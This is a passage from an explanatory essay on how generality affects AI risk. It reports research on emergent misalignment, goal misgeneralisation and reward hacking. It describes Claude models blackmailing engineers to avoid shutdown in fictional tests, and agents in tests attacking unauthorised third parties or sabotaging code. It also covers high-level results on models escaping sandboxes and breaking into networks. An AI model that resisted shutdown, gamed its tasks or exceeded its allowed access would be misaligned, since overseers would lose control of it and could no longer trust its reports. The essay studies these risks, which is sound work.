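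Their explanation is that a model learns during pre-training to imitate the many kinds of character in its training text. On this account, training on bad code strengthens a villainous character, because that character makes bad code more likely, and the model then imitates it in other conversations too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar features in four smaller models. In one of them, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security.

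In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) doubt that a model simply turns evil. They measured how close each of 822 prompts was to the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. Prompts closer to that data tended to get more evil answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the data and how evil the answer was averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and data. Models that were merely told to act evil showed no such consistent pattern.

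They also found that the internal direction behind misalignment can differ between training sets. Removing a medically misaligned model's own direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the direction found in an insecure-code model raised the rate to 15.3%.

These results are good evidence against a single evil switch that works the same way in every model. They fit better with a weaker version of the persona explanation, in which tasks share several harmful features that are more active on some prompts than on others. Either way, a fault spreads unevenly, and developers may be able to partly predict where. But adding a few random characters or words to a question could change how evil the answers were by more than 50 points on a 100-point scale, and distance from the training data did not reliably predict these changes.

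### How easily the effect reverses

The OpenAI team nearly eliminated the misalignment by fine-tuning the insecure-code model on 120 examples of secure code, which left 0.1% of answers misaligned. The same amount of good health advice left 0.5% misaligned, though that model remained more likely to write insecure code. Similarly, in the toy example, training the medical tendency back from 5 to 0 lowers *s* only to 2.5, which leaves the tendency on code at 7.5.

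The cure may be less reliable than these numbers suggest. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) alternately trained a model on risky and safe financial advice. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to fix the model, and it then resisted a second round of training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the model again. They tested only one base model, so this doesn't refute OpenAI's result, but it shows that a superficial difference in the data can make a model appear cured.

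A treatment can also hide the problem. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which treated models passed the standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt contained certain contextual triggers. Domingues and colleagues also tested eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets, on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. Models with similar overall misalignment rates could misbehave in very different ways, so a developer who sees only the overall rate fall may not know what is left to fix.

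### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

The models in these experiments caused many kinds of harm without seeming to pursue any particular goal. Training can also give a system a definite goal that is the wrong one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this problem, called **goal misgeneralisation**, in 2022. The system keeps its skills in new situations but "pursues the wrong goal" (quoted in *The Veto Variable*, 2026).

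*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) recounts the classic example of an agent trained to reach a coin in a video game. The coin was at the end of every training level, so getting the coin and running to the end earned the same reward, and no amount of practice on those levels could teach the agent the difference. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent kept running to the end. The reward was correct, but no one could tell from the training levels that the agent had learned something other than getting the coin.

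Changing the training objective can help agents learn the intended goal. Developers usually maximise average reward, so an agent loses little by doing badly on rare levels where the intended goal and the one it has learned require different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) instead trained agents to minimise their worst shortfall from the best possible result. This reduced goal misgeneralisation but did not prevent it in every case.

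Language models can learn a different rule from the one intended. The 2026 study of position-confounded optimisation trained them on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. Choosing the correct answer and choosing A therefore earned the same reward, and the models learned to favour that position. Their behaviour also changed on data they had never trained on.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that earlier training can determine which goal a model learns. They first trained one copy of a small language model on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to affordability, and another copy on documents that attributed them to a liking for American culture. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations expressing those preferences. The first copy went on to favour cheaper art, transport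 and fashion, while the second took more pro-American political positions, results that no one could have predicted from the cheese conversations alone.

### The same fault in a narrow system

The agent in the coin game was narrow, so goal misgeneralisation can happen in narrow systems too. But with its wrong goal, the agent could only run to the end of a level.

The same applies to bad training data. Suppose the makers of IDx-DR, the program that checks photographs for diabetic eye disease, had mislabelled thousands of diseased retinas as healthy. The program would have missed sick patients, and some might have gone blind. The error might also have spread to kinds of retina that the makers had labelled correctly, because a narrow network also uses many of the same weights for different cases. However, the program's only output is a judgement about retinas, so it could not have started recommending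 crimes or writing insecure code, and its makers would know which judgement to recheck.

A narrow product built on a general-purpose model is only partly protected from flaws that spread across tasks. If a bank fine-tunes a language model on flawed loan decisions, software that accepts only a yes or no from the model will shield customers from any wider change in its behavior, but it won't protect an employee who uses the same model to draft letters.

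### Good behaviour can spread too

If training a model on bad code can make its other advice worse, training it on honest medical advice might make its code better. Recent experiments support this possibility.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and caution about risk. Compared with a model trained on ordinary data with the same amount of computing power, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points. It did significantly worse on three.

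In a more demanding test, they used only health conversations for the 5%. The model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40 out of 1, a large improvement but still a poor score.

When the researchers kept the multi-subject conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, they found no significant improvement, so the choice of topics alone did not explain the gains from training on good traits. The model trained on good traits refused more alignment test questions (24% compared with 13%), but it still scored higher on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only questions that neither model refused.

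Anthropic found that explaining the reasons for good behaviour can help it spread. Some Claude 4 models had blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar scenarios, which reduced misaligned behaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on similar examples that also included ethical reasoning reduced it to about 3%.

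They then tried training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, where the model itself faced the dilemma and could act on its decision. But they worked as well as a dataset 28 times larger made up of near-copies of the test, and the resulting model did better on a broader assessment. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's written principles and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

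Li, Wichers and colleagues combined both approaches on two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. They first taught the models principles through documents, then fine-tuned them on simple conversations that followed those principles. In tests where the models worked as company email agents, misaligned behaviour fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other, far more than with either step alone.

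However, good behaviour doesn't always carry over. Kutasov and colleagues largely blame the original blackmail on safety training that was almost entirely chat and did not prepare Claude to use tools. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later described cases of frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud while acting as agents.

The existing experiments also do not show whether good behaviour spreads as easily as bad. They differ in their models, amounts of data and tests, and a model that already answers nearly every ordinary question well has much more room to get worse than better.

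### What comes from generality and what comes from training

Some spread of flaws across tasks is probably unavoidable in general-purpose AI. To handle tasks nobody trained it for, a system has to reuse what it learned elsewhere, and it may reuse faults along with skills. If a company instead put a thousand unrelated narrow programs behind one chat window, a fault in one wouldn't affect the others, but the bundle would fail at any task for which it had no program.

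How far a fault spreads depends heavily on the training. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by about half on average. Vetter and colleagues found that training on human-written web pages about villains and domination did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same material did. The rates in these experiments therefore apply to particular models and datasets, and better training methods may lower them.

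Generality makes each change to a model harder to check. A developer who fine-tunes a general-purpose model for one task has to recheck its behaviour on others, including open-ended uses that are difficult to test. Good training may have improved the model's performance on those other tasks, but the developer cannot assume so from the training data. Each change to a general-purpose model therefore calls for more caution than a similar change to a narrow one, even if the general-purpose model usually behaves well.

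## Why possible harm grows with generality, and the narrow systems that break the rule

A model that is hard to test needs little caution if it can only do minor damage. How much harm a system could do is therefore a separate question from how well its developers can check it. Generality can increase the possible harm in four ways:

- A fault in one model can affect many industries at once.
- A skill that developers teach for good purposes can also serve harmful ones.
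- A system with many skills can combine them to carry out long plans.
- Dangerous abilities can appear that nobody set out to build.

However, some narrow systems are more dangerous than most chatbots, so generality can't be the whole explanation.

### One fault in many places

Suppose a hundred organisations each use their own narrow system, and each system independently has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. On average, one system fails per year. Now suppose all hundred use the same general-purpose model, which has a 1% chance per year of a fault that disrupts every use of it. The average is still one failure per year, because a 1% chance of 100 failures averages out to one.

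The failures cluster very differently, though. With separate systems, a given year has about a 37% chance (0.99^100) of no failures, about a 0.3% chance of five or more, and effectively no chance (0.01^100) of all hundred systems failing. With the shared model, 99% of years have no failures, but each year there is a 1% chance that the model fails at all hundred organisations at once.

Whether failures happen together makes little difference if each does separate damage that people can repair. If there is an average of one failure a year and each costs £1 million, the expected cost is £1 million a year whether or not they cluster. Clustering matters when the damage grows faster than the number of failures. For example, if one hospital's system fails, ambulances can take patients to the next hospital, but not if the systems at every hospital in the region fail at once.

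As a rough illustration, suppose that *k* failures in the same year cost *k*² million pounds. The separate systems then cost about £2 million a year on average. The shared model costs an average of £100 million a year, because it has a 1% chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage. It would have to be about fifty times more reliable to match the average cost of the separate systems. It might well be somewhat more reliable, since a developer with many customers can afford more testing and can fix a fault for all of them at once.

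Sharing a model is safer when a process needs every part to work. If a product passes through a hundred firms and any failure stops production, the chance of a year without a stoppage is 37% with separate systems and 99% with a shared model.

Real cases are less extreme than either version of the example. Flaws affect some of a model's tasks more than others, so few would disrupt every use of it. Separate systems can also fail together, for example if they all rely on the same cloud provider.

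A narrow product can cause widespread failure if many important organisations depend on it. In July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. Generality makes this kind of dependence more likely, because one model can replace many different products.

### Skills that help attackers and defenders

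A programmer who can find a security flaw in order to fix it already knows much of what an attacker needs to know. Training a model to write and repair software likewise gives it much of what an attacker needs. The model can then help a criminal if it can't detect the criminal's purpose. This can happen even without emergent misalignment, a separate problem in which training on bad examples makes a model behave badly elsewhere.

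Developers try to prevent this by training models to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get round its restrictions on hacking, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI also uses filters and monitors accounts, so this calculation is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed, but it shows why a refusal rate above 90% is not enough by itself.

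Stronger restrictions also hinder legitimate users. OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to interrupt some harmless work, including defending computer systems.

Defenders can use transferable skills too, which is a good reason not to count every such skill as a net danger. When Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model in 2026, it gave the model to companies including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their software before similar models became widely available. Whether the ability to find software flaws does more good than harm depends partly on who gets it first and how quickly they can fix what they find.

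Narrow systems can also have skills with harmful uses, as the drug-discovery case below shows, but a general-purpose model has more of them, in more fields. A company that wants to sell an excellent programming assistant can't easily leave out the knowledge that would help a hacker, a problem that developers of a chess program don't have.

### Combining skills into a plan

Serious harm often takes several steps. Someone who attacks a company's network may have to get in, find a weakness, exploit it, gain wider access and move to other machines. A program that can do only one of these steps leaves the rest to a person, but a general-purpose agent may be able to do them all.

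Suppose a plan has five steps, all of which must succeed, and the system gets one try at each. If it has a 50% chance of success at each step, it completes the plan about 3% of the time. That rises to 59% with a 90% chance at each step, and to 95% with a 99% chance. Steady progress on individual skills can therefore produce a sudden improvement on whole plans. But if the system can't do one of the steps at all, it never completes the plan without help.

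*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of how well models can complete such a sequence. In one benchmark, ExploitBench, models had to build a working attack from each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Every model could trigger the flaws, but that alone gives an attacker very little. Only Mythos Preview could reliably break out of the sandbox, a protective barrier inside V8. It gained full control of the V8 process in 21 of the 41 cases, while no other model did so in any case under the same conditions.

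Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic write that Mythos Preview's ability to combine partial attacks into complete ones concerned them most in internal testing. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, but the benchmark's creators checked the results. The benchmark uses flaws that were already known and repaired, so it measures skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them.

All of these skills belong to computer security, so a specialised hacking system could have them too. A plan requires the right set of skills, and a broader system is more likely to have them. Breadth matters most for plans that cross fields, such as breaking into a bank's computers, deceiving an employee and hiding the money.

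### Hacking ability that Anthropic did not train for

According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and its hacking ability came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous behaviour. The Decoder reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and likewise regards such abilities as a by-product of broader progress in those three areas.

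An expert could have predicted that the model would get better at hacking. Anthropic wanted the model to be better at programming, and attacking software is largely programming. Its pre-training text presumably also included a good deal about computer security.

The size of the improvement was harder to predict. AISI measures progress by the length of the security tasks that models can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

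Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. It also discussed the objection that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests without causing similar alarm. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique. It also supports the idea that hacking ability comes from general progress, since two companies reached similar levels within a few months.

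The ability then improved quickly. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reported that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks by itself at that time. AISI spent five months building a much harder test called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

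In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the new network without human help. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours, at a cost of $168.

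Twelve successes in 12 attempts support a success rate above about 78% on this network, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. They are much weaker evidence about attacks on real companies, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. Even so, all three models faced the same test, and there is a large difference between a model that failed every attempt and successors that never failed.

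OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for hacking, which means that with the right tools and access they can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The Astra results are strong evidence of how capable general-purpose models have become. But *Path to Astra* does not say whether OpenAI trained for this ability, so Mythos Preview is the better example of a dangerous ability that nobody set out to build. A developer that tested only for the abilities it intended would have missed that ability.

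### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre argues that the greatest danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, by which he means competence at cognitive tasks. This combination makes humans unusually effective, and a system with all three at or above expert level could replace people entirely. Aguirre also thinks such a system would be inherently uncontrollable, and he wants its developers to be strictly liable for any harm it causes.

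The chapter *Engineering the future* in *Keep The Future Human* gives examples of systems with only one of the properties. An auction-bidding bot is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, is intelligent. Aguirre considers such systems the least problematic. Systems with two of the properties are more useful but riskier, and take major effort to manage.

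This works well for AlphaGo, which is harmless because it can only play Go. But a program that designs poisons could have the same profile of great skill, little breadth and no autonomy. Aguirre also requires the narrow, capable system to be "very controllable", although that doesn't prevent harm if the person controlling it wants to poison someone.

The possible harm from systems with two of the properties varies just as much. A driverless car, which lacks only generality, can kill people on the road but has few other ways to harm them. An expert chatbot lacks only autonomy, so a person has to act on its answers. That protects against the chatbot acting on a bad goal of its own, but not against a person using its answers to commit a crime. A clumsy general-purpose agent might delete a company's files by mistake, but would probably fail at a long, complicated plan.

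Aguirre's account is most convincing about loss of control, where a system itself acts against the people in charge of it. To do that successfully for long, it would need the autonomy to act, the skill to succeed and enough breadth to counter whatever people did to stop it. The account is much less convincing about misuse, because a human user can supply whatever the system lacks.

Two incidents in 2026 showed that autonomy can cause trouble without a malicious user. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a routine test in July in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some of their safety filters. OpenAI describes the "Hugging Face incident", in which agents taking a hacking test compromised a third party's systems.

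OpenAI later built a simulated test with tempting targets that the agents were not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach them in 56% of tests, while the more capable Astra never did. So a more capable model may be safer in this respect if it is better aligned, although one simulation is limited evidence of how Astra would behave elsewhere.

### A drug-discovery program that designed poisons

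The best-known example of a dangerous narrow system is a program that a small American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, used to invent drug molecules. The program normally favoured molecules that seemed likely to treat a disease and rejected those that seemed toxic. In 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins described an experiment in which researchers made it favour toxicity instead. The experiment was for a conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons.

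In less than six hours, the program proposed 40,000 molecules that met the researchers' threshold. The molecules included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the program predicted would be even more toxic. The researchers had spent years using AI to avoid toxicity and wrote that they had not thought about this kind of misuse.

The program had very little generality or autonomy. It proposed molecules, and people chose the goal. It became dangerous because of its subject. Predicting what harms the body is useful both for avoiding harm and for causing it.

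The danger is smaller than the number 40,000 suggests, though. The researchers made none of the molecules, and many might have been less toxic than predicted or impossible to produce. Chemical weapons also existed long before AI. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with sarin in the 1990s, and for a group like that, making and delivering a poison is probably a bigger obstacle than inventing a new one. The experiment shows that a narrow program can do one dangerous step very well, but not that it could bring about an attack.

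Here a general-purpose model might also make a narrow one more dangerous. Aguirre points out that a rich criminal could already hire chemists, but would have to find them and persuade them to do something plainly illegal. A capable model without effective safeguards could give many more people some of the help that now requires such a team.

### Biological design models

Newer narrow models design biological material. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute released in 2025, was trained on more than 128,000 genomes and can generate new DNA sequences. Like AlphaFold 3, it has many uses in biology but is best classed as narrow AI.

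Also in 2025, King and colleagues used Evo models to design complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They tested nearly 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. Such viruses do not infect people and might help treat antibiotic-resistant infections. But the result shows that a model that cannot hold a conversation can help design something that, unlike a poison, reproduces.

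Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect people, animals and plants out of its training data. This was sensible, and they could do it because they knew which part of biology worried them. The precaution may be less effective after release because, as Aguirre warns, people can probably remove the safety measures from a powerful system if its developer lets anyone download and modify it.

Other protections don't depend on the model. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers' requests for dangerous sequences. Wittmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that some screening software missed them. They did this only on computers and worked with the software's makers on a fix, which raised the share caught to about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The software still needs to improve, but the episode shows that people can defend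 against a narrow danger at a specific point once they know what it is.

### Automated trading

Trading programs can do great damage with hardly any intelligence. On 6 May 2010, the main American share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. US regulators traced the start of the crash to a program that was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts. It set its rate of selling according to trading volume, regardless of price. Other automated traders then bought and resold the contracts rapidly among themselves, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

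In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. A technician had not installed new software on one of the firm's eight servers, and the old code on that server sent millions of unintended orders.

These programs followed rules that people had written, so they are not examples of modern machine learning. But they closely resemble Aguirre's bidding bot, and they show that it belongs among the least problematic systems only if it can't place large bids. The 2010 crash also suggests that the hundred independent systems in the example might not stay independent. Trading firms built their programs separately, but the programs were no longer independent once they began to react to one another in the same market.

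Stock exchanges can limit this damage by halting trading when prices move too fast. That works because the programs act through a few exchanges, which can watch for one clear sign of trouble. A general-purpose agent with access to email, bank accounts and other companies' software can cause harm in many more places, and few of them have anything like a trading halt.

### Generality, domain, autonomy and access

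Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues from risks of this kind that people who doubt AGI is near should still worry about AI. A malicious expert who wants to make a biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological abilities, not AGI. Because AI progress has been uneven, Transformer expects the first society-wide dangers to come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre in everything else.

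This is a strong argument against waiting for AGI before taking precautions, but a weaker argument that generality doesn't matter, because it doesn't distinguish narrow systems from narrow abilities. Transformer also mentions translators losing work and the extreme flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o. But GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, and so are the models that now do much of the translating. Mythos Preview's hacking is also a specific ability in a general-purpose model. A system can have one outstanding dangerous ability because its developers trained it broadly. Transformer also accepts that some risks, such as loss of control, depend on AGI.

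The narrow examples show that the danger also depends on other factors, including a system's domain, meaning the subject it deals with, and its autonomy. Domain explains why a program that designs poisons is more dangerous than AlphaGo. Autonomy allowed Knight Capital's software to lose a fortune before anyone stopped it.

The third is **access**, meaning who can use a system and what it can reach. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency mainly blamed widely available hacking software combined with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and their tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and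 more persistent.

Access to strong models is also widening. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were closer to the best models than in 2025, when they lagged by six to ten months. It did not predict whether these models would match the more recent jump in hacking ability.

Generality still matters alongside these three factors, mainly because it affects them. A broadly capable model is likely to contain some knowledge of dangerous domains even if its developers didn't intend it to, and companies have good commercial reasons to give it autonomy and millions of users. But breadth without much skill adds little danger, so a weak chatbot that can discuss anything needs less caution than an expert model that designs viruses.

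For developers, the most useful difference is when the danger becomes visible. The makers of a drug-discovery program or a virus-design model know its domain from the start and can take suitable precautions, although Urbina and colleagues show that they may not think to do so. The makers of a capable general-purpose model have to check for dangerous abilities across many domains, and check again whenever the model improves. Rules covering only general-purpose models would miss the poison-designing program, and rules based only on a system's intended use would have missed Mythos Preview.

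## The argument that safety must come before capability

General-purpose systems are harder to test than narrow ones, their flaws can spread between tasks, and the most capable could do great damage. Many researchers conclude that developers should not make AI more capable faster than they learn to control it. The proverb "walk before you run" sums up this view, though it is not clear who first applied it to AI. In TIME, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio compared AI development to driving in thick fog, where taking a curve too fast could send the car over a cliff. A commentary in China Daily recommended that countries "slow down a bit to lay a solid foundation for safety".

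In full, the safety-first argument has five premises:

1. More capable general-purpose systems can cause greater harm.
2. Some of that harm is irreversible.
3. Safety practice now lags behind capability.
4. Safety practice can catch up if capability waits.
5. The gain in safety is worth the delay.

The conclusion is that capability should advance only as fast as safety practice allows.

The argument needs all five. If every harm were reversible, developers could release a system and repair it later, as they do with most software. If safety practice could not catch up, waiting would only postpone the danger. Delay also harms people. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, supports slowing down, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he also mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

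The argument also rests on the unstated assumption that every developer waits. If one company stops and its rivals carry on, capability still advances. The argument is therefore about what developers should do collectively, and someone could accept all of it without knowing what a single company should do on its own.

### Three versions

The most demanding version of this argument is that developers should prove a system safe before they build it. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2025), Bengio said that before advancing to superintelligence (AI far better than the best humans in practically every field), scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

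It is hard to say what would count as proof. Aguirre discusses mathematical proofs that a program has some property, such as that a human can shut it down. Researchers can now prove simple properties of short programs, and AI that writes proofs may let them do this for much larger programs. But a proof covers only the exact property stated, and nobody knows how to state "does no harm" exactly. In practice, this version of the argument is usually a demand for very strong scientific evidence.

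In a second version of the argument, developers would build a somewhat more capable system at each step, check it, and continue only if the evidence meets a standard. Under Amodei's proposal, for example, companies would keep training models but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This approach accepts some risk at every step and depends on tests revealing dangerous abilities before they can do irreparable damage.

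Advocates of proceeding in steps disagree about when the checks should happen. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development* observes that the first wave of AI policy, including the EU AI Act, focused on checking models before companies deploy them widely, and it calls for rules that apply earlier. The Hugging Face incident supports that view, because OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test rather than while customers were using them.

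The mildest version of the argument requires only that safety work speed up relative to capability work. Suppose AI will reach some dangerous ability in five years, and safety practice needs eight years to be ready for it. Developers could close the gap by delaying the ability for three years, finishing the safety work three years sooner, or doing some of each. People who think a pause is impossible or too expensive can still favour moving money and researchers into safety. But this version will seem much too weak to anyone who thinks humanity may not recover from the first serious failure, because it allows capability to keep advancing even when the safety work is late.

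### Bans and the precautionary principle

In October 2025, signatories of a statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a conditional prohibition on developing superintelligence rather than a permanent one. According to the institute's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, it would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. One signatory, writing in Asia Times, called this a global ban, in contrast to the temporary pause that people had asked for in 2023.

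The proposal is a conditional ban with no end date. It would amount to a permanent ban if nobody could meet its conditions, and scientists might not reach a broad consensus for decades. The requirement for public support also goes beyond the safety-first argument, since the public could reject a system that every expert considered safe.

People use the name "precautionary principle" for quite different rules about uncertain dangers. Under the modest version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A Nautilus article describes a much stronger version, which requires proof of safety before anyone deploys a technology. The article adds that merely probabilistic confidence in the control of AI is unacceptable.

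That standard is too high. Tests give only probabilistic confidence, so no aircraft or medicine could meet it. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) accepts the core of the precautionary principle, that people have to act on their best current estimate of a risk, even if there turns out to be no danger. But he warns that stronger versions, such as those about who bears the burden of proof, can easily become too simplistic.

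The safety-first argument differs from the strong principle mainly in premises 4 and 5. Its supporters have to show that waiting would achieve something and that the result would justify what is lost by waiting. A person who applies the strong principle can skip both steps and tell the developer to prove that the system is safe.

### From a draughts program to superintelligence

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came close to making the whole argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He gave the example of a program that learned to play draughts (checkers) and could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. He used it to counter the belief, common at the time, that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it.

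Wiener worried most about speed. People might eventually understand anything a machine did, but perhaps only long after it had finished. A factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before the owner learned that production should have stopped six months earlier. To prevent disasters, Wiener wrote, human understanding of machines should develop "pari passu" (in step) with their performance. He also rejected the "naive assumption" that it is always better to rush to use new powers. The programs he considered were narrow by any definition, so the argument does not depend entirely on generality, though a more general system gives people more to understand.

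Other early writers raised the danger without saying whether safety or capability should come first. In a 1951 lecture quoted in *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), Alan Turing said that people should at some stage expect machines to take control. In the 1960s the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any human would design still better machines. He said such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

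Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone (2023), in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describe how the first organisations to take this seriously began as enthusiasts for advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build safe advanced AI, but it later gave up trying to hasten such AI and worked on its dangers instead. Now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), it wants the whole field to stop.

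The mildest version of the argument is based on "differential technological development", an idea Bostrom introduced in a 2002 paper. It means trying to slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. For instance, vaccines should come before new biological weapons. Bostrom preferred this to bans because a profitable technology is probably impossible to suppress everywhere, and for some technologies a single violation could be fatal.

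However, Bostrom argued in that paper for developing superintelligence early, because it could help people deal with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology, and because they would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. Developing technologies in the right order is a sensible aim, but it is a reason to delay AI only for people who already think AI is the greater danger.

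The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), which researchers developed at a conference, moved closer to the safety-first argument. Under the principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and risks must be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact". AI that improves or copies itself must be subject to strict safety and control measures. More than 5,000 people have signed the principles, perhaps partly because they do not require anyone to delay work on capabilities.

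In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter said that developers should build powerful AI only once they are confident that its effects will be positive and its risks manageable, and that they must be more confident the larger the possible effects. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause would not apply to AI research in general or to products already on sale. More than 31,000 people signed the letter, but the leading labs did not pause.

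Amodei still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that period could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He thinks models had become good subjects for safety research by 2026, so an extra year or two would be far more valuable. This is a serious objection to the 2023 letter, but it applies only to safety research on the models themselves. Governments could have used six months in 2023 to write rules or hire inspectors.

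Demands grew stronger in 2025. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) set out MIRI's view that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, the expected outcome is human extinction. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, argued the same in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and called for an international halt. The October statement followed a month later and has more than 106,000 signatures. In July 2026, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, had proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

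In his essay that September, Amodei, who heads a leading AI company, accepted the conclusion in some form. He and MIRI still disagree about how much evidence developers need before each advance, and much of that disagreement comes from premise 2.

### Which harms people can undo

Bostrom calls a harm "endurable" if its victims can recover and "terminal" if it kills them or permanently cripples their prospects. He treats scale separately: a fatal car crash is terminal for one person, while a worldwide recession is endurable for humanity as a whole. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom stresses that endurable harms can still be horrific, and gives a world war with conventional weapons as an example.

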